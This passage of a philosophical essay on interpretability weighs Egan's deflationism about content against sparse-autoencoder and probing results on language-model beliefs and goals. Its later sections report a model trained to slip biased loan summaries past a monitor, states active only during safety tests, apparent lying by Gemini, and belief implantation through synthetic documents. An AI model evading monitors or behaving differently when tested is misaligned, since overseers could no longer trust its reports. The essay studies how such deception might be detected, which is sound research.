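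Later results look better for the realist. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time on average. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in a small autoencoder had matches in all five larger ones. Broad features sometimes vanished in larger autoencoders, as others had reported, but some returned in still larger ones.

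| Study | Model | Features per autoencoder | What changed | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | random seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | random seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | random seed | about 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | two embedding models | about 4,000 | size of the autoencoder | about 70% |
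| Peng and colleagues | two embedding models | various | training texts | 26–59% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models and sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require that the detecting weights match. The type of autoencoder also affects how many features reappear. In GPT-2, an older type that penalises the total of the levels had 81% of its features reappear in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a newer type that keeps exactly 64 features active. But the older type reconstructed the activity less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the newer type.

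Gerasimov and colleagues also asked which features reappear across runs. Removing stable features made the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones made only a modest difference. The unstable features filled much the same region of activity space in each run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane, a more crowded version of the three features in two units. The autoencoders found the plane but not the individual features.

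So in GPT-2 the choice of seed matters least for the features that individually affect the model's predictions most. A realist about vehicles could treat the stable features and the shared region as a whole as vehicles, and attribute the unstable directions to the analyst's choices. But stability isn't enough to show this, because all 96 autoencoders had the same built-in preference for few active features and might agree for that reason. Peng and colleagues would reply that the preference produces agreement because the model's states really are combinations of a few features.

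In a control experiment that bears on the dispute with Mace and Roskies, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic methods could still label many features convincingly. A search for directions with plausible contents would therefore have found "vehicles" in a network that had learned nothing. Comparing directions across seeds revealed the loss of stable features without using any labels, which supports Egan's view that we can identify vehicles separately from content.

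### What would make one decomposition privileged

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They argue that we should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different research goals may call for different decompositions. Part of their case is that mechanisms contain other mechanisms and no level is the only real one. For example, a firing neuron contains ion channels that open and close.

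Egan can accept this, since a neuron and its ion channels can both be real. The six-feature and nine-feature descriptions of coloured shapes are a harder case for her, because they divide the same activity at the same level in different ways. But the standard that Williams and colleagues propose could also justify choosing one decomposition, if that decomposition predicted the effects of interventions better than its rivals whatever the research goal.

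We could run such a test on the three-feature layer by taking the state (−1, 0) again, removing f₂ at the level each description gives it, and observing what the three readers do.

| Description of the state | State after removing f₂ | Levels it predicts for f₁, f₂, f₃ | What the readers output |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₂ + f₃ | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| f₁ + 2f₂ + 2f₃ | (0, −1.732) | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1.5 |

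The first description predicts the result exactly, while the second wrongly predicts that the f₁ reader will be on. (Before the removal, even the first description is only roughly right. It gives f₂ and f₃ a level of 1, but their readers output 0.5 because the two directions interfere.) So what the network does, and not just brevity, now favors f₂ + f₃.

An analyst still has to decide which interventions to try, which outputs to measure and how much extra complexity to accept for a better prediction. The analyst could vary these decisions, without labelling any features, and see whether the same decomposition came out best each time. That would be good evidence that the decomposition describes the network's own organisation. If the best decomposition changed with the decisions, pragmatists about vehicles would be right, at least for that network.

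Some recent work moves toward identifying vehicles by their effects. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, warns that infinitely many sets of directions can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. It reports that the location of causal effects is stable across trained networks, even when the learned directions vary across autoencoders. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features have similar directions and whether removing them has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass the output test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether a feature that passes would get the same name in both autoencoders. If the names often differed, researchers would have identified a vehicle by its effects while still disagreeing about its content, as Egan's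 account allows.

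## Claims about a model's beliefs and goals

When researchers report that a direction exists in a language model and has effects, they usually also say that the model knows its answer is false, believes someone is testing it, or has a goal its developers never intended. Each of these statements combines several claims, and Egan's account treats only some of them as glosses.

### Four claims in one sentence

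Suppose a team reports that a language model knows whether a statement is true. Their evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the model's internal activity. Their report makes four claims:

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A certain direction in the model's activity is a real part of how the model works | Other methods or other runs find no such direction |
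| Correlation | Activity along the direction is high for true statements and low for false ones | The pattern fails on new topics |
| Intervention | Pushing the activity along the direction changes the model's answers | The answers stay the same |
| Meaning | High activity means "this is true" | Philosophers disagree |

The claims about the vehicle, the correlation and the intervention belong to what Egan calls the theory proper. These claims may be false, but experiments can test them, even though the features researchers find depend partly on the method they use. Egan treats the claim about meaning as a gloss.

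Saying that a model "knows" or "believes" something also describes how the model uses the content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, for example that an earthquake has happened. A system that believes this is very different from one that has it as a goal. A deflationist can treat this difference as causal. Believing that a door is open normally leads someone to walk through it, while wanting it to be open leads them to push it. On this reading, which extends what Egan says, the attitude belongs to the theory proper even if the content is a gloss.

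### Harding's tests for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns philosophers' conditions for representation into tests for language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the approach with grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should choose "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers test whether the model carries information about the subject's number by training a probe to read "singular" or "plural" from the model's activity and checking the probe on new sentences. They test whether the model uses this information by removing it, leaving the rest of the activity intact, and seeing whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

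These tests correspond to the correlation and intervention claims. Chalmers notes that Harding adds a third condition, that the state must be able to misrepresent. Millière and Buckner think the standard of correctness has to come from a theory of what the state is for. With that standard, they say, it is possible to test whether a particular mistake came from misrepresentation. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers check whether the probe reads "plural". They then shift the activity towards "singular" and see whether the model corrects the verb.

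A deflationist can accept every result of this test. Suppose the wrong reading accompanies the wrong verb, and changing one corrects the other. An engineer could use that information to repair the model, whether or not anyone calls the original state a misrepresentation.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers similar conditions but does not tie representation to success. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Yetman requires that a state carry exploitable information about a feature and help produce robust behaviour related to that feature. But researchers may disagree about which feature the behaviour is related to. For example, when a model answers quiz questions correctly, its behaviour is related to the truth and usually also to what most people think.

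### Truth or common belief?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that a probe trained to detect truth may instead have found something like "widely believed by experts". Suppose that truth and common belief agree on 950 of 1,000 statements, and that the other 50 are surprising truths or popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A direction in the model that follows common belief perfectly would still match the truth on 95% of the statements.

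| Statements | Number | Correct as a truth detector | Correct as a detector of common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and common belief agree | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Truth and common belief differ | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

The direction also carries a good deal of information about truth. If half the statements are true and the 50 exceptions are split evenly between surprising truths and misconceptions, it carries about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. So it easily passes a test that requires only that a state carry information about truth.

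A noisy direction that followed truth could also score 95%, but if its mistakes were random, it would get only two or three of the 50 exceptions wrong. On 200 new exceptions, it would get about 10 wrong, while the direction that follows common belief would get all 200 wrong.

Real probes have failed in a similar way. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two relevant directions. Activity along a general direction tracks whether a statement is true, while activity along a "polarity-sensitive" direction reverses when the statement contains a negation. A simplified example shows what happens to a probe that adds the two.

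| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Affirmative and false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Negated and true | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negated and false | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly but performs at chance on negated ones. If the polarity-sensitive direction had more weight in the probe, it would misclassify every negated statement. Training the probe on both kinds of statement would reveal the problem.

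No further data could decide between two labels that apply to exactly the same cases. In standard logic, a statement is true exactly when its negation is false. A direction that tracks truth therefore tracks "has a false negation" equally well, whatever statements researchers test. Egan would let researchers use the more convenient label, while a realist would have to explain why one of them is correct.

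Correlational data alone also cannot remove a less artificial doubt. Even if researchers have shown that the direction follows common belief, someone could still say that it means "true" and that the model is mistaken about the Great Wall, as many people are. The way the model uses the direction can help. If the direction drives answers to "What do most people think?" but not to "Is this true?", "widely believed" is the better label. If it drives answers to both, and no other test favours one label, the choice resembles the one between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" for the frog.

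Egan's deflationism therefore applies only to doubts that would remain after all the tests. It does not justify relying on a probe that tracks a claim's popularity instead of its truth, because more data can reveal that mistake.

### Belief and the thermometer

Egan extends her comparison with measurement to everyday talk of belief. The number in "20°C" identifies a physical condition of a room, but that condition need not have all the number's properties. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, as converting to 68°F and 50°F shows.

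Orlandi reports that Egan treats the sentence "it is raining" in "Ana believes that it is raining" the same way. We use the sentence to pick out a "causal complex" in Ana, which helps us predict and explain what she does. It doesn't follow that Ana's brain contains anything built like a sentence. Egan calls this everyday psychology shallow, meaning that it doesn't describe how the brain realises beliefs.

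Saying that a language model believes Greg lives in Italy does not imply that the belief has separate parts for Greg and Italy, though it may. Chalmers describes experiments by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to determine which name went with which country. For Egan, whether a belief has such parts is a question for experiments like these, not for the grammar of the sentence reporting it.

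Orlandi finds the comparison with temperature measurement illuminating but incomplete. We can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what choosing another scale would mean for belief. Degrees of belief offer a partial answer, since a probability of 0.2 and odds of 1 to 4 describe the same confidence on different scales. But these scales measure only how strongly someone believes something, and replacing "raining" with "snowing" in a description of what they believe is not a comparable change of scale.

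Orlandi adds that we need to distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is. Egan could tell these states apart by their effects, since only the belief normally makes Ana take an umbrella. Orlandi also asks why the sentence about rain picks out the state that makes Ana take an umbrella and not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist answers that Ana bears a real relation to a representation of rain. Egan could answer that rain normally causes the state and that the state causes behaviour suited to rain. This explains why the sentence is useful, but a realist who ties content to such causes will say that Egan has described the very relation the realist means.

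Chirimuuta doubts that beliefs need support from science. Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, she separates the "space of causes", in which science explains things, from the "space of reasons", in which people justify what they think and do. She thinks that leaving belief or representation out of causal explanations does not discredit either. She worries that Egan, if forced to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures of people, would keep the scientific one.

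Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that everyday psychology both finds causes of behaviour and judges behaviour by standards of rationality, so we do not have to choose between these roles. People who try to meet those standards become easier to predict, which makes the two roles hard to separate in practice.

The exchange affects what a probe of a language model can show. On Egan's view, evidence about a model's internal causes can count for or against its having beliefs, which it could hardly do if belief belonged only to the space of reasons. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous database. It might answer every question about rain sensibly, but no common state would produce the answers, so Egan would have a reason to deny that "it believes that it is raining" picks out a cause of what the machine says.

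### Two meanings of "deflationism"

In debates about AI, "deflationism" often means something else. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the view that all attributions of mentality to large language models are misplaced, and uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some are appropriate.

Egan's deflationism is about content in general, including the content of human thoughts. It cannot by itself show that language models have no beliefs, since the same argument would show that people have none. A realist about content could still deny that language models have any, for example because their training gave them the wrong functions. Someone who accepts Egan's account could also say that a model believes something.

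Grzankowski and colleagues examine two arguments that models lack minds. The first is that models' successes are fragile. A model that fails when someone rewords a task may lack the ability it seemed to have, just as a student who does well only on one tutor's arithmetic tests may have memorised the answers. The second is that, given a model's causal history, something less than thought explains its behaviour.

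"Deflating Deflationism: A Critical Perspective on Debunking Arguments Against LLM Mentality" considers two arguments against attributing mental states to language models and finds neither decisive. The first is that models' humanlike behavior fails to generalize, and the second is that it can be explained without mental states. Some failures may not show a lack of thought. A model may fail to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake resembles a problem of perception more than one of thought. The paper defends a modest inflationism, the view that everyday practice gives us some reason, open to correction, to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to models. It recommends more caution about consciousness.

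This position fits well with Egan's shallow account of belief. A deflationist should still take fragile performance seriously, because it is evidence about what causes a model's answers. If the answers about the same fact change with every rewording of the question, "it believes this" may not pick out a single state that causes them.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers wants researchers to work towards "thought logging", a system that lists a model's most important attitudes as they occur. The log might record the goal of winning a chess game, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

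Chalmers avoids disputes about minds by allowing generalised attitudes that even a thermostat can have, since it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. He thinks current methods provide only parts of a thought log. Probes usually require researchers to know in advance which propositions are true, and sparse autoencoders find concepts more readily than propositions. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, consists of sentences but may not accurately reflect what led to the answer.

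One of Chalmers's examples shows how a belief report can predict too much. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also advised people to fly there to see the tower, which fits the report that the model believed the tower was in Rome. But when a prompt began with the statement that Rome has a tower and left the name blank, the model did not supply "the Eiffel Tower". A deflationist can say that the belief report is a poor gloss because it leads us to expect connections that the altered model lacks.

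Chalmers answers the objection that we don't need attitudes such as beliefs and goals because a model's algorithm already predicts everything it does. He replies that an algorithmic explanation might be too complicated for people to follow, would not give the system's reasons, and might miss patterns that hold across many cases. Egan can agree with the first point, since one purpose of a gloss is to make a theory easier to follow. She would want the theory proper to capture the patterns by describing causes. Chalmers thinks the algorithmic explanation will often predict better, and he does not claim that attitudes give the best explanation for every purpose.

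Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model is enough to find its beliefs. A probe may not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A builder who is unsure whether a wall is load-bearing may accept that it is when planning the work, because a mistake would be expensive. He might not accept it if he were only deciding where to hang a picture. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. A probe for "load-bearing" could score equally well whether it detected belief or acceptance.

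They therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with behavioural tests in many settings, some that vary the evidence and others that vary the practical stakes. This proposal suits a deflationist, because whether a state responds to stakes or to evidence is a causal question. It also constrains the use of "belief", because the tests could show that "acceptance" describes the state better.

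### Predicting behaviour from one number

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's view that having a belief means being predictable when treated as an agent who has it. They think an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief but is not necessary. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two.

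Smith and colleagues accept that this method may leave details open, and they doubt that there is always a deeper fact about which of several similar propositions someone believes. For example, someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Egan would agree about this indeterminacy.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they asked three questions about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision.

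They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Each question has its own a and b, and b is above zero, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because one number could encode any behaviour if the equations were unrestricted.

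Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose a model gives a player a 25% chance of being the werewolf. A bet that gains 4 points if he is and loses 1 if he is not has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so the model should accept it. If the bet gains only 2 points, its expected value is −0.25 and the model should refuse it. Other questions presented the same choice as an explicit probability threshold or as different penalties for different mistakes.

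Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict another group. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would give 50%) and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, a single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions for these models also remained accurate for an area, or a way of presenting the choice, that the researchers had left out when fitting the equations.

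The bets and costs are also relevant to Friedman and Duede's worry, although Smolin and Wilder did not set out to separate belief from acceptance. They varied the stakes while keeping the case the same. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to switching its decisions where the instructions required. We would expect this if the stakes affected its decisions but not its estimate.

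A further experiment tested whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the model's reasoning. "The model believes that he is the werewolf" may therefore be true of one run and false of another.

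Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is really belief, and they did not look for z inside the models. Their number works much like Egan's temperature. It summarises a pattern, and its scale comes from the probabilities the models report. A Dennettian would already count the successful predictions as good evidence of belief. Egan would also expect a causal complex behind them, which the study does not identify.

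### When does a prediction need a goal?

Goals are harder to establish. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Reducing the training loss is an obvious candidate for the model's goal, but they compare this to saying that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness. Fitness is what selection favoured, and we would not expect the animal to think about it.

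In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust internal representations, but that desires also require stable dispositions to act. In their view, models' behaviour in games is some evidence of such dispositions but doesn't establish them.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained on invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another instance of it used the summary to decide on the application. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor missed.

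We could say that the model has the goal of getting those applicants rejected, or it may only have a habit of describing them harshly, which training reinforced. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training environment was so narrow, but they say the question needs further investigation. One test would be to tell the model about a change in its situation, without further training, and see what it does.

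| What changes | With only the habit | With the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor starts to penalise harsh wording | Harsh summaries continue | The model tries something else, such as leaving out an applicant's strengths |
| Nobody is monitoring the summaries any more | Harsh summaries continue | The model may mention nationality openly |
| The second instance now approves applicants with harsh summaries | Harsh summaries continue, and more of these applicants get loans | The model stops writing harsh summaries about them |

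If we understood the whole mechanism, we could work out each of these results from its causes without using the word "goal". In practice we do not, and saying "it wants these applicants rejected" lets us predict a method that nobody has seen the model use. Saying "it describes these applicants harshly" is enough if we only need to predict the next summary under the old conditions.

The difference between the columns is also real on the deflationary view, because a mechanism that chooses among outputs by their likely effect on an outcome differs causally from one that always produces the same wording. Egan can include that difference in the theory proper. The gloss describes the outcome, for instance as "these applicants are rejected" or "the decision matches the biased records". Experimenters can distinguish between these two descriptions by telling the model that the records now favour those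 applicants.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid uncertainty about what a model believes by putting a belief into it themselves. They write many documents about an imaginary world in which something is true and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues say that several groups, including Marks and colleagues in 2025, have used the technique successfully. But Slocum and colleagues found that the belief does not always take hold, especially when the supposed fact is implausible, so researchers still have to test the model as they would any other.

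### Can a gloss support a warning?

If the content of a model's states depends partly on the interests of whoever describes the model, it may seem irresponsible to delay a product or accuse the model of deception on the basis of that content.

This objection does little to weaken warnings, because they mostly concern what a model will do. Suppose researchers find a state that is active during safety tests and inactive otherwise, and show that switching it off makes the model behave as badly in tests as it does elsewhere. They can warn that good test results will not carry over to ordinary use before deciding whether to gloss the state as "this is a test" or "this prompt looks artificial". They should still try to find out which gloss describes the state better, because the model's behaviour outside the laboratory could depend on which is right.

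Mistakes about correlation are a greater danger. Suppose engineers use the direction that follows common belief as a lie detector, with an alarm whenever the model's answer disagrees with the direction. The model knows which of the 1,000 statements are true. It answers 990 honestly and lies about 10 of the 950 on which truth and common belief agree. The detector catches all 10 lies, but it also raises an alarm for the 50 honest answers that contradict common belief. Only one alarm in six is for a real lie, and the engineers would blame the model for correcting popular misconceptions. Calling the direction's content a gloss would neither cause nor excuse this error.

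Predicting a model's behavior is not enough to show that it is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They contrast this with simpler cases, such as a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without the insect doing anything, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which is probably just responding to the name. A poker player who bluffs fits the definition, because the player acts to make an opponent believe something false.

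We can often tell deception from a learned habit by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside may seem to be fooling its owner about needing the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens doors. A deflationist can use this test too, because it is about what the dog's behaviour depends on.

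Role-play is a harder case. In one test that Smith and colleagues describe, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but added descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The answer would count as dishonest under the benchmark, but Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

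In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. A further experiment helped them judge whether this was a lie. After prompts like the one about the President, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked, but they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim that it was Qwen. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

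If every gloss that fits the results implies that a model tried to mislead someone, that claim does not depend on which gloss we choose. If some imply deception and others imply role-play, and no test could separate them, Egan's account gives us no other fact that would decide between them. We could still warn people that the model's statements are unreliable in those conditions, but we should not claim the evidence shows that it lied.
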